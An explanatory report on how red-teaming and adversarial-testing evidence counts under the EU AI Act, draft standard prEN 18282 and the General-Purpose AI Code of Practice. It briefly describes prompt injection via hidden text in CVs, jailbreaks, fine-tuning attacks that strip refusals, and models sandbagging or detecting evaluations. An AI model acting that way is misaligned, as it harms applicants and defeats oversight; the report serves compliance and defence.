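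One presumption in Article 42 requires no standard or certificate. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting in which customers will use it, the Act presumes that the system meets Article 10(4), which requires data to take account of that setting. The recruitment firm could benefit if it tested the tool on applications from the countries and occupations it serves. This presumption does not extend to security.

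### Where NIST and OWASP fit

A provider does not need any of these presumptions. According to Longterm Wiki's March 2026 summary, the Commission's page *Standardisation of the AI Act* says that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers may choose any other framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* adds that providers may ignore the standards and rely on their own reading of the law, with help from books, guides, websites or legal opinions.

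Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a provider may use any European, international, national or industry standard, or even its own internal specification, to support its claim that it meets the requirements. None of these carries a presumption of conformity unless the Commission has cited it.

Under point 7 of Annex IV, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must list the cited harmonised standards the provider has applied, in full or in part. If the provider has applied none, it must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, including a list of "other relevant standards and technical specifications applied". The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's guides belong in that list. A lawyer might question whether a broad guidance document is a technical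 specification, but the provider would need to mention it anyway if it shaped those solutions.

The annex requires a detailed description of the solutions, so the list alone is not enough. A statement such as "We red-team our product in line with OWASP guidance" only names a document. The firm would do better to give the edition and the parts it used, the requirement of the Act each part was meant to serve, and what its testers did. It should also explain where it departed from the guidance. OWASP and NIST did not write their documents to match Article 15, so the firm itself has to connect them to the article's requirements.

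EN 18286 has created a gap in Point 7, which requires the detailed description where the provider has applied "no such harmonised standards". A provider that has applied EN 18286 could argue that it need only list that standard. That would be absurd, because the provider could use a quality management standard to avoid explaining how it dealt with security. A sensible authority would apply the rule to each requirement separately and ask for a description wherever no cited standard covers that requirement.

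Article 17 supports this reading. It requires the quality management system to cover the standards the provider will apply and, where harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant requirements, the means the provider will use to meet those requirements. A firm that follows EN 18286 conscientiously should therefore already have written down what it uses for adversarial testing.

A framework could also gain legal effect indirectly if a standard's normative references make it part of the standard's requirements. Smith explains that once the Commission has cited the standard, the referenced document effectively becomes part of the route to the presumption of conformity. If a cited cybersecurity standard required testers to follow a particular OWASP procedure, following it would help a provider obtain the presumption. A mention in the bibliography or an explanatory note would not have this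 effect.

The table ranks the main kinds of document by legal effect. Documents with the same rank have the same or nearly the same effect, but those in rank 4 can differ greatly in how convincing they are.

| Rank | Kind of document | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption for the requirements it covers | EN 18286:2026, for quality management |
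| 1 | Common specification | Same presumption; a provider that departs from it must justify an equivalent solution | Fallback power of the Commission |
| 2 | Certificate or statement under an EU cybersecurity scheme | Presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers it | Depends on the scheme and on what the certifier examined |
| 2 | Declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act | Counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it demonstrates the required level | Only for products within the scope of that law |
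| 3 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No presumption; model providers can use it to show compliance | Covers models, not high-risk systems |
| 4 | European standard or draft without a citation | None of its own; usable as evidence | prEN 18282, on cybersecurity |
| 4 | International standard or voluntary framework | None of its own; usable as evidence | ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, OWASP's guides |
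| 4 | The provider's own test procedure | None of its own; usable as evidence | Whatever the provider can justify |

### Who judges the evidence before a product goes on sale

The software firm can assess its own recruitment tool because recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III. For the uses in points 2 to 8, Article 43(2), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets an assessment procedure that does not involve a notified body.

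artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out this procedure, known as internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the product meets Articles 8 to 15, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match what the documentation describes. If satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

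Under Annex VI, the provider reviews the evidence already in its file and does not have to run new tests, so weak red-teaming earlier in development can go unnoticed. The provider also has an interest in a favourable result. It could ask someone outside the development team to review the attack reports, though the annex does not require this.

For biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, such as software that identifies people in video footage, harmonised standards affect who carries out the assessment as well as the burden of proof. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that its system meets Articles 8 to 15 may choose between internal control and a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. EN 18286 does not cover those articles, so applying it should not be enough to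 give the provider a choice.

Normally the provider may choose any notified body designated for its type of AI. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

For AI in products under Annex I, such as a surgical robot, the provider generally follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. If the product also has a use listed in Annex III, the July amendment gives that same procedure priority. According to Recital 20 of the amendment, including high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body where the product law allows it.

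A notified body has far more power to question test results than a reader of the finished file. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets it examine the full technical documentation and, where relevant, the training and testing data sets. The body can also demand more evidence or require the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

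A notified body that doubts a low attack success rate could ask for another round of testing with more skilled testers or more attempts, and could then have its own staff attack the system. The annex does not define "adequate", so the notified body must decide how much effort is enough.

The notified body can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means and making a reasoned request. A provider that built its system on another company's model may not have those parameters. Unless the provider has secured that company's help in the written agreement that Article 25 requires, the notified body might be unable to finish its work.

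The notified body issues a certificate if the system passes; otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. After the sale, the provider must still tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, which for a generative system may include a switch to a newer model. The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system and may run additional tests on the product as part of those audits.

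### What market surveillance authorities can test afterwards

Once a product is on sale, a market surveillance authority can check the provider's evidence and test the product. Under recital 33 of the amendment, the AI Office has the same role and responsibility for the systems it supervises.

The authority can access source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that testing and checks based on the provider's documents have proved insufficient. It can also examine the product directly, because the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could therefore open an ordinary customer account for the recruitment tool, upload CVs that contain hidden instructions and see whether the rankings change.

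The same regulation requires authorities to take due account of test reports from accredited conformity assessment bodies. Accreditation means a national accreditation body has confirmed the tester's competence for a particular kind of work. A report from a well-known but unaccredited security consultancy may still convince authorities, but they have no such duty to consider it.

Other bodies can prompt a test. An equality body that suspects the recruitment tool of discrimination can ask for the documentation. If that isn't enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, Article 77 allows the equality body to ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. National authorities without their own specialists should eventually be able to use the EU testing facilities that Article 84 requires the Commission to designate.

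If the authority finds that the tool breaks the rules, it must order the firm to correct the tool, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which under Article 79 can be no longer than 15 working days. That leaves little time to start proper adversarial testing, so a firm that intends to defend its product needs the evidence on file before an investigation begins.

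## The draft European cybersecurity standard and its testing clauses

prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is the best available sign of what testing will earn a provider the presumption of conformity with Article 15(5), the Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist attack. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, sent it to public enquiry in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has no legal effect, and its cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice.

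A free sample of the draft includes the contents list, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, but ends before the first requirement. The headings of the testing clauses are therefore free to read, but the requirements under them are not. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80.

### From circumstances to documentation

Clauses 5 to 12 follow the order in which a provider would do the work. The provider first sets up an overall framework (clause 5), then works out the circumstances its system operates in (6), looks for vulnerabilities (7) and threats (8), and decides which risks matter (9). After that, it selects measures (10), tests the system (11) and documents each stage (12).

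The recruitment firm might apply the sequence like this. Its tool reads CVs from strangers and influences who gets an interview. The model may treat text in a CV as an instruction, which is a vulnerability, and some applicants have a motive to exploit it, which makes them a threat. The firm decides the risk is relevant and adds a filter that removes invisible text. It then attacks the tool with the filter on and records the results.

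In this order, each test checks a measure against a risk that the firm has already identified. Many companies instead red-team by attacking first and sorting the findings afterwards. They could still use those findings, but would have to connect each one to a vulnerability, a threat and a measure. Clauses 7 and 8 each contain a heading on these links.

Clause 10 groups the measures by the five types of vulnerability in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. Each type has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving an attack, and for controlling its effects. An attack success rate covers only some of these headings. If 3 of 300 hidden instructions change a ranking, the firm also needs to know whether its monitoring detected those three.

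Clause 10.6 deals with threats to generative models, including large language models. In the DIN edition it starts on the same page as clause 11, so it takes up less than a page, while the five threat types before it fill about eleven pages. It also has no subheadings for prevention, detection and the rest.

The definitions are more helpful for generative AI. The Act does not mention prompt injection, but the draft defines two forms of it. Attackers can enter instructions into the system themselves (direct prompt injection) or place them in a document, web page or other data that the system processes later (indirect prompt injection), such as instructions hidden in white text in a CV. A provider that follows the draft could hardly argue that such attacks are not a cybersecurity problem.

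Some of the definitions overlap. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, but the draft's definition also covers data that a system uses or retrieves while running. A malicious document in a company's search database could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A test report should describe the attack, because an inspector may not be able to tell from the label alone what the testers did.

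### The testing clause

Clause 11 opens with general requirements and a list of test types. The table shows the headings that follow. The examples are for the recruitment tool and do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Heading | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Life cycle triggers | The laboratory updates its model, so the firm repeats its tests |
| 11.4 | Poisoning resistance testing | Testers add false hiring records to a copy of the tuning data and see whether rankings change |
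| 11.5 | Adversarial testing | Testers hide instructions in CVs |
| 11.5.4 | Attacker knowledge assumptions | Testers attack first as ordinary applicants, then with a copy of the firm's instructions to the model |
| 11.6 | Confidentiality testing | Testers try to extract other applicants' details |
| 11.7 | Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Testers use very long CVs to make the model lose track of its instructions |
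| 11.8 | Composite and red-team testing | Testers choose their own methods and combine several attacks |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | The firm compares the results with its limit of 1% |

The draft standard puts adversarial testing and red-team testing under separate headings, whereas Annex XI of the Act gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing. If a firm writes only "we carried out adversarial testing" in its file, a reader would be unsure which of the two it means.

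The free sample contains no definition of red-teaming. Its roughly alphabetical list of terms breaks off at "operational vulnerability", but cross-references give the numbers of some later entries. "Prevent" is 3.2.37 and "respond" is 3.2.38, so there is no entry between them, where "red-teaming" would normally fall. Because the order is not strict, a definition could still appear later. The heading of clause 11.8 does not show whether every provider must use a red team or only those whose systems carry certain risks.

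The heading on attacker knowledge covers a subject that Article 15 does not mention. An applicant who knows nothing about the tool has to guess which hidden instructions will work, while a former employee may know how the filter recognises invisible text and can write an instruction that gets past it. If 300 attempts fail, they are much stronger evidence of security when the testers had the former employee's knowledge. Two attack success rates are also hard to compare unless both reports state what the testers knew.

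In the CEN-CENELEC text, clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12 all start on page 39, so the requirements for exploitation testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria together take up less than a page. That is too short for a full procedure with lists of attacks, numbers of attempts and scoring rules. Annex A gives examples of circumstances, threats, vulnerabilities and measures, but none of its headings mentions examples of tests. A provider would probably have to write the detailed procedure itself or take it from other guidance.

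### Outside frameworks, objective criteria and alternatives

The draft has no normative references, so it does not require providers to follow any outside document. A provider could comply with it in full without consulting anything from NIST or OWASP, and following a NIST or OWASP document would not automatically satisfy any clause of the draft.

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) notes that documents from bodies such as NIST may shape harmonised standards by becoming established on the market and influencing the state of the art. The Commission has been stricter about accepting outside standards as substitutes. It found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, partly because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk.

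The scope of prEN 18282 refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If the criteria were numerical, such as a maximum attack success rate, a provider would know in advance what result it needs. But one figure could hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a surgical robot. The standard could instead require each provider to set and justify its own limit, which would add little to Article 9(8). A firm that chose a lenient limit might then claim the presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to prove the limit was too lenient.

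In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission described the checklist it will use to assess the finished standards. Under that checklist, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources.

Red-teaming fits this checklist badly. Two red teams can attack the same tool and find different weaknesses. Requiring skilled testers with enough time would make the exercise demanding, but that is a requirement about competence and resources. The committee could avoid the problem by specifying what the testers must attempt and what the system must withstand, but this would help only if testers could measure the result reliably.

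Principle 3 in the introduction lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The recruitment firm may need this option because it cannot inspect the laboratory's model for hidden triggers without access to the weights. It could instead ask the laboratory for evidence and test the model's behaviour from outside.

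The same freedom could weaken the standard. A firm might claim that a red team was not reasonably attainable because it cost too much, and an authority would have to decide whether cost is a good enough reason. Whether Principle 3 covers tests as well as protective measures is also unclear. The draft defines a measure as an action to address risks or to ensure compliance, which is broad enough to include a test. But introductions to standards do not normally contain requirements, so a provider would be safer if the clauses allowed the alternative.

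Principle 4 adds that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. One successful attack by an inspector would therefore not prove that the firm had failed to follow the standard, though it could still count against the tool under Article 15.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI, not conventional cybersecurity such as protecting servers and passwords. Article 15(5) has no such limit, because someone who steals an administrator's password can alter the rankings just as effectively as someone who manipulates the model. Even if the firm fully conformed to the standard, it would still need separate evidence on its conventional security.

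Data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights are also outside the draft's scope. A tool could resist every hidden instruction and still rank women below equally qualified men. JTC 21 is preparing separate standards on bias (prEN 18283) and on datasets (prEN 18284).

The draft applies to high-risk systems, though providers of other AI systems may use it too. It does not set tests for general-purpose models as such. A frontier laboratory could use methods from clause 11, but following the standard would give it no presumption of conformity with Article 55.

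A separate draft, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), covers risk management and also went to enquiry in May. The methods in prEN 18282 feed security risks into the provider's overall risk management process rather than setting up a separate system. Misuse by recruiters, such as the questions about parental leave, falls mainly under that overall process.

prEN 18229, a series on trustworthiness, covers robustness against ordinary errors and faults, the subject of Article 15(4). Sources number its parts differently because the committee has rearranged them. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Part 2 used to cover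 accuracy and robustness, and one DIN entry still has that title above a summary about transparency.

DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project. A month earlier, the enquiry on logging and cybersecurity was nearing its end. The committee may reuse work from the old Part 2, but robustness is clearly behind logging and cybersecurity. The recruitment firm could therefore have a cited standard for handling attacks but none for handling badly scanned CVs.

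### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

JTC 21 told member states that the extended deadline for the high-risk standards was August 2026, according to its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service gives August 2025. prEN 18282 missed both dates. CEN-CENELEC should have sent it to enquiry by 27 August 2025 but did so on 7 May 2026, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue.

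JTC 21 told member states that the work was delayed because the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many participants takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties for recruitment tools will begin on 2 December 2027 even if no security standard is ready.

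The standards bodies had already changed their procedure for the delayed AI standards. In October 2025 their two technical boards agreed to skip the members' formal vote that normally follows the public enquiry if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that JTC 21 will then deal with the comments in the next version. The boards also asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not name.

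The shorter procedure saves time but removes a chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a commenter showed in June 2026 that clause 11.8 let providers choose unskilled attackers. If the national members still approved the draft, the weakness could remain in the first edition, and the Commission would have to deal with it before citing the standard. The shorter procedure also makes the draft a better guide than usual for providers planning ahead, because there is little opportunity to change it between approval and publication.

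The enquiry closed in July 2026, on slightly different days in different countries. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result.

The quality management standard gives a rough idea of the remaining timetable. Its draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC published the standard nine months later, and the Commission cited it eleven weeks after that. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be published in February 2027 and gain its legal effect in late April, about seven months before the recruitment firm needs it. The iTeh catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but its date for the quality management standard was wrong by six months.

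The Commission wrote in February that it had no plans for common specifications, the technical rules it can set itself as a fallback. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Critics object that private organisations write rules with public legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked the Commission about this before complaining to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It pointed out that the Court of Justice of the EU treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies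 dominate the work.

The Commission answered that the committee needs people who understand the technology, many of whom work for AI companies. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude them. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

That survey does not settle the argument. "Independents" may include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who pays them. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them. This lack of access also makes it hard for critics to prove that large companies dominate.

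The defenders can also point out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. Such organisations still report that long procedures and high costs limit what they can do.

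*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, acknowledges that the European standardisation system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades, but describes it as poorly equipped for newer problems such as the risks AI poses to consumers.

Gornet and Maxwell object more specifically that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and need a court's judgment. They still think standards can help encourage good practice. Their objection is weaker against prEN 18282, since testers can observe whether a hidden instruction changes a ranking. But it applies again when someone has to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable, because each one may deprive an honest applicant of an interview.

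Access to the text is a separate dispute. In March 2024, in the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal, but not for drafts or minutes. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, whose members sell the documents. The Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting process.

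For the recruitment firm, the price of the draft is a small part of the cost of testing. It is a bigger obstacle for a student, a journalist or a rejected applicant who wants to know what security the law will require. The public enquiry lets outsiders comment on a draft, but without the minutes they cannot see why the committee chose a particular test or rejected a stricter one.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. In an announcement two days later, the Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to press for more transparency. The Commission is free to reject these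 suggestions. They came four months after the enquiry on prEN 18282 had closed, so any new openness would mainly help people following later drafts, such as the one on robustness.

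## General-purpose models: the Code of Practice and the Commission's own evaluations

Frontier laboratories already have a duty to carry out adversarial testing, so they cannot wait for a European standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. To show compliance under Article 55(2) of the Act, a laboratory must therefore either follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Neither route gives a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office has to judge the evidence itself.

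### What a provider gains by signing

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance.

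The main benefit of signing the Code is easier supervision. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, enforcement against signatories focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. Other providers must show how they comply and report their measures to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, another law firm's alert, adds that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing, so these providers can still sign.

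Signing the Code does not settle whether a provider complies with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the independent experts' text of the safety chapter, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Suppose a laboratory follows every measure, and the AI Office then finds that its model gives usable help with a biological weapon. The AI Office can treat the laboratory's adherence as one piece of evidence and ask for an explanation. If the laboratory had instead followed a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the AI Office would have to disprove conformity.

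### Who has signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the European Commission's list. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures.

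A company's name on the list of signatories does not show that it red-teams anything, because providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties it covers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes their statement with the chapter in its online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

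We found no revision of the Code. Its drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The testing requirements can become stricter without a revision, because the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art".

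### From a list of risks to a decision

Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must then identify the risks of a particular model, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and start again. The signatory must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market.

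Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Automated tests are enough for these.

The main evaluations, covered by Measure 3.2, must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, so a fixed set of questions is not enough. The measure lists red-teaming as one possible method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Signatories must still do adversarial testing, because Article 55 requires it. Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

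Measure 4.1 of the Code asks the signatory to define tiers of risk based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code does not set a maximum attack success rate. For biological weapons, the signatory might set a tier at which the model lets a novice complete a laboratory procedure that would otherwise need an expert. It could test this by giving the same harmless practice task to novices with and without the model.

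The signatory must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model and attackers may get around its safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. However, the signatory writes its own tiers, and a generous tier could make a dangerous model look acceptable. The Code guards against this mainly by requiring the signatory to justify the tiers in its Framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted.

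The Code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. A signatory is presumed to meet Measure 8.1 if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how to interpret this measure and offers a checklist for it. The study could help an inspector find out who accepted a bad red-team result, but it does not cover test methods.

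### What counts as a good evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out detailed requirements for evaluations. It requires scientific rigour, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation lacks internal validity if, for example, the model saw the test questions during training. It lacks external validity if, for example, testers give the model no internet access but the model will have it when customers use it. Reproducibility means that another team can repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

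The appendix also requires testers to draw out the model's full capabilities, a process called elicitation. Testers may give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, train it further or write better prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must at least match what likely misusers could achieve and how customers are expected to use the model. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly.

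The institute compares these requirements with what companies report. One of its examples is an evaluation that gives a model five attempts at a task and counts a success if any of them works. A model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Testing with a single attempt would therefore greatly understate what the model could do for a criminal who can keep trying.

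Signatories must test their safeguards separately. An attacker may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, or a fine-tuning attack, in which they train the model further until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning attacks matter most if the laboratory plans to publish the weights.

The signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. Suppose a version without safeguards answers 80 of 100 dangerous laboratory questions correctly, and the public version answers 3. The first figure measures the model's capability, while the second depends on its safeguards and on how hard the testers tried to defeat them. A report with only the second figure would not show how much damage a successful jailbreak could do.

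### Who carries out the evaluations

Internal evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A good programmer who knows no biology may not notice that a model's answer about a virus is dangerous. The appendix requires that the team have adequate access, information, time and resources. A provider that gave excellent testers only two days with the public chatbot would have trouble claiming to meet this requirement.

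The laboratory must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. The laboratory does not need an external evaluation if it has shown that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

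Where suitable, external evaluators should get the model's internal data, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need relevant expertise and must follow security and confidentiality rules. These requirements go beyond Article 55.

External testing continues after release. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not take legal action against evaluators for their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. A signatory's disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Having one consultancy test a model before launch is therefore not enough to meet the Code's requirements, unless the exception for similarly safe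 models applies.

### NIST, ISO, OWASP and international standards

The recitals and Measures 1.1 to 10.1 of the safety chapter do not name NIST, ISO or OWASP, but they use the phrase "international standards" twice. In Recital (d), the signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. Under Measure 7.3, they are to describe how far their security measures align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". The measure's example of such guidance is a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation.

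This gives a NIST-based test programme little advantage. NIST is a national agency, so a lawyer could dispute whether its guidance is an international standard, though it would count as "other relevant guidance". But that phrase appears in a measure about protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access, not about red-teaming. For red-teaming, a signatory can use any method that meets Measure 3.2 and the appendix. A test designed with the help of a NIST document counts because of its quality.

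### What the AI Office receives

The Act lets a provider keep its technical documentation until an authority asks for it. Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without waiting for a request. The AI Office can allow up to 15 extra business days if it considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and has an interim report.

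The signatory must report all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks. It must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's capabilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also describe the access and resources it gave its testers, and attach any available reports from external evaluators. It must explain its choice of external evaluator or, if it used none, which exception applied.

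Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can help the AI Office spot a careless scoring rule, such as one that counts a dangerous answer as a refusal because it begins with an apology. But so few samples will usually miss rare failures. If 5% of the model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and 60 samples would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can request more samples, and signatories must also include any test run that materially affects their understanding of the risk.

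The laboratory must update the report if, for example, someone develops a much better way to evaluate models. It must normally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents. If its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the laboratory learning of the model's involvement.

### How the Commission can check the results

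The Commission can ask a provider for documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If these are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then ask the provider to take measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.

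*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August.

The Commission can request access to a model ranging from sending it prompts through an API to obtaining its source code and weights. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

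The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could see which attacks the Commission was trying and block those particular prompts during the evaluation. Switching off logging cannot prevent the model itself from detecting that it is being tested.

Evaluators also need to be independent. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the expert had with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This flexibility may be necessary because the Code encourages laboratories to hire the same kind of specialist. If every contract were disqualifying, the Commission could struggle to find people who had recently tested a frontier model.

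The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work through the EU's procurement procedure. Providers may raise concerns about an expert's independence, and the Commission may end the appointment if they prove the expert does not meet the criteria.

In urgent cases the Commission can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if an infringement is apparent at first sight. A dangerous red-team result could help meet the first condition, but it would not by itself show an infringement, because the Act allows models to carry some risk.

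If the Commission plans a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. In three weeks, a provider can organise its existing test records but would hardly have time to run a new evaluation of a frontier model.

Providers should keep those records for a long time, because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question, or after the day it stopped if it was continuous. A request for information restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

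### Requests and investigations since August 2026

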